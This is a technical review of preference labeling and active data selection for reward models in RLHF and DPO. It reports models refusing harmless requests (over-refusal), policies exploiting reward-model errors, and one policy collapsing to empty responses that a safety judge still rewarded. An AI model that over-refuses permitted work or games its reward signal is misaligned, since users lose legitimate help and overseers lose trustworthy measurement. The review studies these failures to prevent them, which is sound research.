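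### Helpfulness and red-team comparisons

The most direct evidence of failure on ordinary cases comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), for which crowd workers made two sets of comparisons. In one, they asked a model for help with everyday tasks and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses (red teaming) and chose the more harmful of the two, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The researchers trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all red-team data in steps of 10%.

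Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on red-team comparisons did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. In the coherence example, missing data would lead to guessing and an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy below 50% means the reward model learned a rule that is wrong for the other kind of comparison. Declining a request probably wins most red-team comparisons and loses most helpfulness comparisons, so a model trained on only one kind would learn a preference about declining that is usually wrong for the other.

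*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports a similar test on Anthropic's published data. It measured accuracy on helpfulness comparisons and also used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each jailbreak came with a safe response and a harmful one.

| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful response scored higher |
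|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Red-team only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

Training on red-team data alone produced a reward model that was very hard to fool with jailbreaks but no better than chance at recognizing a helpful answer. This failure is serious, though milder than the one Bai and colleagues found. Training on both red-team and helpfulness data recovered most of the accuracy on helpfulness but kept only about half of the resistance to jailbreaks. *Distributional Preference Learning* attributes the remaining problem to hidden context. Labelers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harm, and the reward model has no information about which standard applied.

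The conflict reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When Bai and colleagues counted each red-team comparison ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. They suggest that reward models may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models do this more successfully. Not every mixture of data involves such a conflict. For example, adding comparisons between summaries did not reduce large models' accuracy on the original data.

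### Refusing harmless requests

The same imbalance affected the policies. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a simple refusal is probably enough to score well on red-team prompts, and refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. Data collection made this worse because workers continued each conversation from the more harmful response, so the data rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request after the first turn, such as explaining why it was harmful. Using more helpfulness prompts in policy training partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also recommend having workers choose the better response instead of the more harmful one.

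Refusing harmless requests is now called over-refusal. A common test for it, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is safe despite the verb.

Early results showed that safety data can easily cause over-refusal. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), a model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of a set of test questions. On three general benchmarks, it scored within about a point of a model trained with only 100 safety examples, so the benchmarks did not reveal the overcaution. These models learned by imitating written answers, without a reward model, but their data was skewed in the same way.

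*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes both over-refusal and its opposite, answering requests that a model should refuse, as still common despite substantial safety training. Newer tests are designed to identify the cause. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents 580 prompts, 340 of them safe, and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal. For some types of prompt, the unsafe versions remove or change whatever made the original safe, so comparing a model's responses to the two versions shows whether it is reacting to the request or just to a word. A second set tests models in conversations with several turns.

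Some developers now address over-refusal in the comparisons used to train reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model, describes comparisons in which a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a normal answer is preferred to an unnecessary refusal when the prompt is safe. Because refusals are preferred in some comparisons and rejected in others, a reward model can't predict the preferred response without taking the prompt into account.

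### Difficult examples in DPO

Hard comparisons can also harm a policy that trains on them directly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a comparison's difficulty by its held-out loss. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, recorded its loss on each comparison in the other half, and then swapped the halves. They did this three times and averaged each comparison's three losses. A high average means that models trained on similar data still tend to predict the wrong winner. Comparisons with a high average were mostly also the ones that models took longest to learn, and models from different families learned the comparisons in a similar order.

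Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the UltraFeedback dataset, including the harder half of the comparisons lowered the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%. Models trained on only the easier comparisons did about as well in random order as in order of difficulty, so the benefit came from leaving the hard ones out.

On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, training on the easier half raised Mistral 7B's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% and Llama 3 8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of the gain came from longer responses, which the benchmark's judge tends to favor. Correcting for length reduces the gains from 16 and 10 percentage points to 12 and 7.

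The researchers tested whether wrong labels or training settings explained the failure. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of comparisons did not restore performance, and neither did changing the learning rate or mixing random comparisons into every batch so that the hard ones did not all arrive together. They conclude that difficult comparisons exceed the model's capacity. In support, they report that a 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 81%.

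The label test makes it unlikely that most of the hard labels were wrong, but they could still have been unreliable. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong, and if the labels were random, reversing them would not change their accuracy. A more careful test used a reward model to choose which labels to reverse, and the win rate rose by less than one point. That is evidence against ordinary mislabeling, but it can't rule out near-ties, which have no correct label to restore. The trend with model size comes from curves fitted to three models of one family on about 7,000 comparisons, so the two percentages are rough.

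These experiments tested DPO policies, not separate reward models, and Gao and colleagues say that this limits how far their principle applies to RLHF. For example, the pairs that Melikidze and colleagues chose for uncertainty were poor training data for DPO policies but did not harm reward models.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that the problem is how DPO handles hard comparisons. They counted a comparison as harder when AI models had rated its two responses closer together. In each of the two datasets that Gao and colleagues used, the ratings differ by less than one point in about half the comparisons. When Pang and colleagues trained on 5,000 comparisons from each of three difficulty levels, the policies got worse as the rating differences shrank. This is probably because DPO can reduce the probability of both responses when they are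 similar, including the preferred one.

Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for most comparisons but sets aside the 7,387 with the smallest rating differences. On those, the policy only learns to imitate the winner. This probably makes labeling mistakes less harmful, because in a near-tie the loser would have been almost as good to imitate. The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B, with the method of Gao and colleagues in the middle column.

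| Benchmark | DPO on all comparisons | DPO on the easier half | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding prompts. It was also sensitive to the cut-off for using imitation. When Pang and colleagues used imitation for about half the dataset instead of the closest tenth or so of pairs, the length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. The results suggest that a few near-ties can be useful with the right training method, but they don't support collecting them in bulk.

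### When hard prompts help

Hard examples look much better in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) had models attempt each training problem five or ten times and ranked the problems by how often the models failed. They then used GRPO to train each model on a tenth of the problems. The table shows the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

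| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems beat training on the easiest by 22 to 31 points, but beat training on a random selection by only 1 to 5. On a second task, tracking objects as they changed places, the lead over random selection was larger, at 4 to 15 points, but the test had only about 125 problems. The paper also reports that only training on the hardest problems improved a model's results on a difficult math competition, from 33% to 40% of 15 questions, or one more question solved.

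GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Hard problems are therefore more useful for training, as long as some attempts succeed. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had mixed results, compared with 19% on random problems and 4% on the easiest.

This is consistent with the DPO results because "hard" means something different there. Pikus and colleagues call a problem hard if the model often gets it wrong, and an automatic check supplies the right answer every time. In the DPO studies, a hard pair of responses is one that a model or judge has trouble telling apart, so harder pairs also tend to have less reliable labels. Pikus and colleagues tested only mathematics and puzzles, so their results cannot show whether the policies became worse at ordinary conversation.

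If training on easy examples were enough, developers could avoid labeling most hard ones. Research on easy-to-hard generalization, including Hase et al. (2024), studies how far this is possible. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes a test in which models trained on small problems and then attempted larger ones, with size measured by the graph describing each problem. Every method except plain imitation of worked answers improved results on the larger problems, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

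Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They ranked the examples in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. Training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty. Easy data can therefore improve performance on somewhat harder tasks, but it does not replace hard data. More importantly for active selection, a model trained only on hard examples may not improve on easy ones. These studies mostly concern tasks with right answers, and the results may differ for preferences.

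### Testing for ordinary failures

A single accuracy figure can hide all these problems, so developers should test reward models separately on three kinds of pair.

| Test pairs | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary pairs | Two responses to a question drawn from everyday traffic | Lower accuracy than a reward model trained on the same number of random comparisons |
| Obvious pairs | A good answer and a copy with its words shuffled | Accuracy well below 100% |
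| Hard pairs | Two plausible answers, one with an error that an expert has confirmed | No improvement after training on selected comparisons |

Whether a reward model's accuracy is good depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between responses from their first model, but on only 67% of those between responses from later, better policies. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of telling good responses apart, but 67% would be very poor on pairs where one response is obviously better.

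Obvious pairs are most useful when the two responses differ in a single quality. In the two-feature example, shuffling the words changes coherence but leaves truthfulness roughly the same, so the reward model with a = 0 would score about 50%. An accuracy well below 50%, like the one Bai and colleagues found, would mean that the reward model had learned to penalize that quality. Tests for over-refusal need both safe prompts, where a good answer should beat a refusal, and unsafe prompts, where a refusal should beat a harmful answer. With only safe prompts, a reward model that always favored compliance would get a perfect score.

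Accuracy also ignores the size of the reward gap. Suppose a is 0.05 instead of 0. The reward model gets every coherence pair right, but it gives the clear answer from the earlier table 0.95 and the jumble 1, so training still rewards the policy for becoming incoherent. Developers should therefore check that the reward model ranks obvious pairs correctly and by a large margin.

Even a reward model that passes these tests may fail on responses that appear only after policy training. Bai and colleagues checked for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other to grade it. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's mistakes. The researchers warn that both reward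 models may share the same weaknesses. This is especially likely with selected data, because if neither half contains a pair that differs in coherence, neither model will learn to penalize incoherent responses.

People should therefore also read some of the trained policy's responses to random ordinary prompts, ideally beside the starting model's responses to the same prompts. Bai and colleagues had crowd workers compare policies from different stages of training and found that the improvement did not match the reward model's predictions. A small sample can be enough if the failure is common. For example, the template that Cundy and Gleave's policy learned would have been obvious after reading two or three responses.

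### Mixing in ordinary comparisons

When a test shows that a reward model fails on ordinary cases, the natural remedy is to add ordinary comparisons to its training data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. After trying several mixtures, Meta trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data helped especially with pairs where both responses were safe, as is usual in everyday use.

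Other developers keep the two kinds of data separate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a helpfulness reward model on general conversations and a smaller safety reward model on adversarial prompts, so a single score doesn't have to combine two standards. But if the safety model also scores responses to ordinary prompts during policy training, it can still give low scores to harmless answers that are unlike its training data.

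In the two-feature example, if two responses differ by 1 in coherence and the true value of a is 3, each label carries 0.045 units of Fisher information about a. About 200 such labels would be enough to estimate a with a standard error of 0.33, which easily rules out zero. But modern language models rarely write nonsense. If only one random pair in 100 differs in coherence, finding 200 such pairs would take about 20,000 random comparisons.

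Constructed comparisons, such as those with junk examples or unnecessary refusals, can teach a reward model about failures that current models seldom produce but that a policy might learn. Random comparisons cover common qualities that nobody thought to test. They also limit the kind of performance loss that Kaushik and colleagues measured when question-answering models trained only on successful attempts to fool a model. A developer can train on part of the random slice and keep the rest for testing.

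## How many labels selection saves, after costs

Papers on active learning usually report how many labels a method saves. But developers also pay for labelers' time, the computing that selection requires and the work of building the system, so a method that needs a third fewer labels may save no money.

### What a fair comparison includes

In a fair comparison, the active method and random selection draw from the same pool, get the same number of labels and use the same training procedure. Researchers repeat both with several random seeds, because the differences are often small enough to come from one lucky run. They also count every label and hour of computing, including those used to tune the method.

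The computing needed for selection is easy to overlook. In each round of the ActiveDPO experiments, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 responses and calculated a gradient for each to choose 50 comparisons. Choosing 50 comparisons at random would require only 100 responses. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost far more than the extra computing. That is plausible, but their labels came from a reward model, so the experiments include no human labeling costs to compare with the cost of computing.

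### Savings against random selection

The clearest savings on human judgments come from BAL-PM, which adds a term for variety among prompts. Melo and colleagues found that it needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on Reddit summaries, and about 68% fewer on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. All the training labels came from Reddit summaries, so the second figure measures how well the training carried over to new material. The news test set was fairly small, at 2,284 comparisons.

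The labels were stored judgments from real people, so both figures reflect ordinary labeling errors, but not any extra time that selected comparisons might take to judge. Performance means the average log-likelihood of the test labels, which is the Bradley–Terry penalty with its sign reversed. A model can improve on this measure by becoming less overconfident, without picking more winners correctly, so the number of labels saved in reaching a given accuracy could be different.

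The experiments also used 33,083 labeled comparisons for validation, to decide when to stop each round of training, which is more than the roughly 24,000 that each method selected. Random selection used the same validation set, so the comparison between methods was fair, but a developer with a budget of a few thousand labels could not copy this setup.

Other favorable papers report better results from the same number of labels but don't say how many labels were saved. The published version of *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), which compares eight scoring rules, reports that the same number of labels gave significantly better results when the method could also pair responses to different prompts. This gives the method many more pairs to choose from. But a labeler then has to read two prompts and decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem, which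 could easily take longer and produce less consistent answers.

ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random selection, but Lin and colleagues note that methods tend to differ less on larger models. They use this to explain why ActiveDPO performed about as well as the other methods in one test. They also expect little difference between methods on very noisy datasets.

ActiveUltraFeedback reports the largest saving for policies. Its 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons did better than 60,000 random ones, though with an AI judge and a pool that included many weak responses. Other studies had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues' method lowered performance on some tasks, and Gleave and Irving found no significant gain.

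### When the policy writes every response

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests active selection in a common case, where the policy being trained writes all the candidate responses. The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on new comparisons throughout training. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. AI judges labeled the comparisons, and the main measure was the trained policy's win rate against its starting model, according to the judge for that setting.

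The judges included DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, a reward model specialized in safety; and three versions of GPT-5. The paper reports 27 combinations of model, task and judge, with three random seeds for each selection method. The table shows how often each method had the higher average win rate, and the last column gives active selection's average lead in percentage points.

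| Judge | Combinations | Active selection higher | Random selection higher | Average lead of active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | 7 | −4.5 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | 0 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | 6 | −7.6 |

Many individual differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, and nearly all of the lead with Beaver comes from one model, Gemma-2B. The results with GPT-5 are more consistent. On general instructions, policies trained on randomly chosen pairs won 53–58% of comparisons with their starting model. Policies trained on actively chosen pairs barely improved, winning 49–52%.

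Win rates can also hide serious damage. The researchers tested every policy on seven standard benchmarks and found that some had lost much of their general ability. In one run, Gemma-2B's responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The policy still had a win rate above 70% under Beaver, because an empty response is harmless.

Active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from this kind of collapse on the harmlessness task. Its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa with random selection, but hardly changed with active selection. Both averages come from very uneven runs. Under Beaver, two unaffected runs and one that lost 28 points would produce about the same mean and spread.

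The protection did not extend to every setting. On general instructions with Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points on average with either method. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B had a similar loss on the same task, but only with active selection. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. With three runs per combination, that difference could be due to chance.

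Active selection also made each training cycle about 20 times as long. Choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. The difference looks prohibitive partly because the AI labels cost so little. Even if all 625 training steps had needed a full cycle, the extra time would have been about 30 hours on one GPU. If an hour of GPU time costs no more than an hour of labeling, saving 900 human labels at two minutes each would cover that cost. But the method had no consistent advantage over random selection.

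These results do not rule out every form of active selection. The method in this study first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the widest reward gaps, as measured by the scores DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. It did not look for near-ties, high Fisher information or variety. Wide gaps in quality are also harder to find when one policy writes every response. The paper suggests that such a policy already produces informative pairs, so random selection gets most of the benefit. The study did not test models with 70 billion or more parameters.

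### Finding rare content

Selection has a much clearer advantage when useful examples are rare, as in Lewis and Gale's news titles. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to detect content such as threats, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats.

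The pipeline scored a large random sample of traffic with the latest classifier, then selected items for labeling in three ways. It selected some at random, so that part of the data would still resemble ordinary traffic. Others had high scores in some category and were likely to be violations, and the rest had scores closest to 50%. The researchers changed the mixture over time as different categories needed more work.

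Researchers tested the pipeline by training two classifiers that started with the same 6,000 public examples. Over three rounds, each classifier scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's traffic, and the researchers added about 2,000 of them to its training data, chosen by the active pipeline for one classifier and at random for the other. About 40% of the actively chosen items violated at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

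Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the actively selected examples and 0.03% of the random ones. At those rates, 6,000 labels would include about 40 threats with active selection and two with random selection. Finding 40 threats at random would take more than 130,000 labels. The classifier trained with active selection also improved more in every category, but the experiment does not show how many random labels would have produced the same improvement.

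Choosing the items took little computing, because the classifier was small and the text already existed. Checking the labels took more work. When almost every item is harmless, a labeler who marks them all harmless will agree with an auditor nearly all the time. For each category, Markov and colleagues therefore audited 10 items that labelers had marked as violations and 10 that the classifier rated above 50%. They also trained separate models on the two halves of the data and flagged any label that contradicted the model trained on the other half. If auditors found mistakes in more than 30% of a sample of the flagged labels, labelers relabeled all the flagged items.

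The classifier still picked up misleading patterns. Earlier versions confidently rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, which Markov and colleagues attribute to bias in the training data. They added 69,000 constructed examples in which similar wording was hateful when applied to people and harmless when applied to objects. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Sending people the cases AI gets wrong

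*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer production system that saves human work in a different way. The online retailer Wayfair uses it to check whether a picture can serve as a product's main image. The picture must meet 11 rules, such as having no visible person and showing enough of the product's front. For each picture, a small network estimates whether an AI model would judge it correctly, both with and without extra reasoning. If the model is unlikely to be right either way, a person reviews the picture.

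On 1,405 test pictures, the AI model was right 69.3% of the time when it always used extra reasoning. Accuracy rose to 82.8% when people reviewed 21.7% of the pictures. The study counts every human review as correct. On that assumption, people would have to review about 44% of the pictures to reach the same accuracy if the pictures were chosen at random, so selecting which pictures to review halved the number of reviews.

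A much simpler rule did almost as well. It sent people the pictures on which the AI model reported low confidence, and reached 82.0% accuracy with 20.0% under review. The more elaborate system's main benefit was that it used less reasoning, but it needed 7,953 human-labeled pictures for training and tuning. Wayfair already had these because it requires human review before launch, and Lyu and colleagues state that their comparison is not a claim about saving labels.

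Active learning selects examples whose labels would improve an uncertain model, while Wayfair's system selects cheap labels that are probably wrong. These can be different cases. For example, a reward model may be uncertain about a comparison that an AI judge labels correctly. The two methods' savings also have different baselines. Developers who divide labeling between AI and people usually compare their cost with that of having people label everything, which makes the percentage saved look larger than a saving measured against random selection.

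### Correcting AI preference labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, apply this approach to preference data. They start with a random quarter of the dataset and proceed as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, using written criteria.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the comparisons by the winner's score minus the loser's, where the winner is the response GPT-4o preferred.
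3. At the top of the ranking, the reward model strongly agrees with the label, so the label is probably right. At the very bottom, it strongly disagrees, and the developers reverse the label automatically.
4. People label comparisons just above that bottom group, where the AI label is doubtful but a reversal would be risky. Each round covers 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the full dataset.
5. The developers retrain the reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels. They include each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels do not drown it out.
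6. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the full dataset, and DPO trains a policy on the result.

People labeled 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (about 9,700) and 7% of the Reddit summary comparisons (about 6,500). Reward model accuracy reached 89.6% on Anthropic's data and 88.0% on the Reddit data, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o's labels. On Anthropic's data, the resulting policy beat its starting model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained entirely on human labels.

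The random baseline used the same number of human labels and was much less accurate. But it simply mixed those labels with the AI ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the right cases. Another experiment, which started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, shows how much the training steps matter. The table gives reward model accuracy after five rounds.

| Version | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
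|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repetition or removal of doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The targeted labels alone added about one point. Most of the improvement appeared only when the developers also repeated those labels and left out doubtful AI ones. Random human labels might have benefited from the same treatment.

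Xu and colleagues used existing human judgments instead of collecting new labels during the experiments. They first trained a reward model on all of these judgments and reversed every label that contradicted its predictions, which changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% of those for the summaries. They did this because both datasets contain many mistakes, and policies trained on the changed labels did perform better. But the changes also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. Real people would be judging the most doubtful comparisons in the dataset, so their labels would probably be noisier. The figure of 6–7% is best read as what the method needs when labelers are unusually consistent.

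### Labels that people never see

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines selection with labels that the policy produces itself. The policy answers each question eight times. The most common answer becomes the preferred one and the rarest becomes the rejected one. Questions whose answers vary a lot go to an expert labeler, while most of the rest go straight into training.

A policy can also give the same wrong answer every time. To catch such cases, the method also sends the expert some questions with consistent answers, choosing those least like the questions the policy is known to have got right. In each of the three datasets, at least 82% of the labels chosen this way were wrong. Uncertainty sampling would have skipped these questions.

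GPT-5, given the correct answers, acted as the expert and judged 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The next table shows Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct) after the last round.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert labels | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Selected expert labels | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
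| Selected expert labels, the policy's own labels and new questions | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

Better selection accounts for about a fifth of the total gain over random selection on GSM8K, none on MATH and about 60% on WebInstruct. The rest comes from the policy's own labels and from new questions the policy wrote. These extra labels take no expert time, but they rely on counting matching answers, which works only when a question has a short final answer. Preferences about tone or style would need some other test of agreement.

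### A few hours of expert time

Experts can also improve the instructions that AI labelers follow. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of math tutoring, where each remark by a tutor gets one of 30 labels. Six language models from different companies labeled 6,595 remarks using an early version of the instructions. Two experts then labeled 120 remarks on which the models disagreed and explained each decision in writing. Another AI model used these explanations to revise the instructions.

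The six models then labeled 4,032 other remarks. Their combined accuracy rose from 53.4% with the early instructions to 64.9% with the revised ones. The work took each expert an average of 2.8 hours, or just under three minutes per remark. When the experts instead edited revisions that an AI model had proposed, accuracy stayed between 52.0% and 53.7%.

The experts had also revised the instructions themselves over six months, and the models reached only 57.8% with that version. But the two experts did the three-hour task after finishing this longer project, on which each estimated spending about 300 hours, so they already knew which boundaries were difficult. The result therefore doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. The study also had no comparison group of randomly chosen remarks, so it shows that expert explanations helped, but not how much of the benefit came from choosing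 remarks on which the models disagreed.

### The break-even point

None of these studies measured the total cost of selected and random labels with people doing both. A simple calculation shows what a saving in labels has to cover. If selection saves a share s of the labels, it still saves labeling time as long as the average selected label takes less than this many times as long as a random one:

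break-even time ratio = 1 / (1 − s)

| Labels saved | Break-even time ratio |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 33% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 68% | 3.1 |

Suppose a developer needs 6,000 labels on randomly chosen examples, at two minutes each, or 200 hours of work. Selection reduces the number to 4,000, but if each selected example takes three minutes to label, the total is still 200 hours.

A ratio of 1.5 is probably high for comparisons, because close pairs take longer to decide but not to read. The drift-diffusion model predicts that deciding takes 1.7 times as long for near-ties. If the two minutes consist of 90 seconds of reading and 30 seconds of deciding, the average then rises only to 141 seconds. At that rate, the 4,000 labels take about 157 hours, which saves 43 hours. Tasks with more thinking and less reading, such as looking for a mistake in a short proof, would come closer to the break-even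 point.

The formula leaves out fixed costs. Suppose that building and running the selection system takes the equivalent of 40 hours of labeling, and that selected labels take 1.2 times as long as random ones. With a third fewer labels, the project that needs 6,000 random labels would spend 160 hours on labeling and 40 on the system, for a total of 200 hours, the same as with random labels. A project that needs 30,000 random labels would save 160 hours. Small projects therefore have the least to gain from active selection, even though the cost of each label may matter most to their developers.

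The share saved should also come from tests with human labels, because simulated labelers can make it look too large.

### Dividing 5,000 labels

A developer who wants to try selection without relying on it could divide a budget of 5,000 labels as follows. The numbers are illustrative and assume the aim is to train a general-purpose reward model.

| Use | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selected comparisons, for training | 2,500 | 50% |
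| Random comparisons, for training | 1,000 | 20% |
| Random comparisons, for testing | 1,000 | 20% |
| Repeats of earlier comparisons | 500 | 10% |

The random training comparisons keep common cases in the data and give the selection method a starting point. They also allow an early test, in which the developer trains one reward model on all 1,000 of them and another on the first 500 plus 500 selected comparisons. If the second model is no better, the developer can label random comparisons instead of the remaining 2,000 selected ones.

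With 1,000 random test comparisons, the margin of error on an accuracy of 70% is about three percentage points. The margin for the difference between two reward models is similar if exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the comparisons. A smaller test set would miss most of the differences that studies of selection report.

Half of the repeats should come from selected comparisons and half from random ones, and the same labeler should see each comparison again some days later. If labelers agree with themselves about 80% of the time, the difference in self-agreement between the two groups has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small enough to notice if agreement on selected comparisons is ten points lower. Recording how long each answer takes costs nothing extra and gives the developer a measured time ratio for the break-even formula.

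With this division, selection applies to only half the labels, so the total saving is smaller than the papers' percentages suggest. If selection saves a third, the 2,500 selected comparisons replace 3,750 random ones. Without selection, the project would have needed 6,250 labels instead of 5,000, so the saving is 20%. At two minutes per label, that is about 42 hours. If selected comparisons take two and a half minutes each, the saving falls to about 21 hours, before subtracting the cost of computing and engineering.

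The shares should depend on the purpose. A developer training a classifier for rare violations, like OpenAI's, has reason to select a larger share, because random training examples would contain almost none. A test set of 1,000 random items would also include only about one violation if violations occur once in 1,000 items. Estimating the share of violations that the classifier misses requires at least a few dozen violations, and finding 30 at random would take about 30,000 labels.
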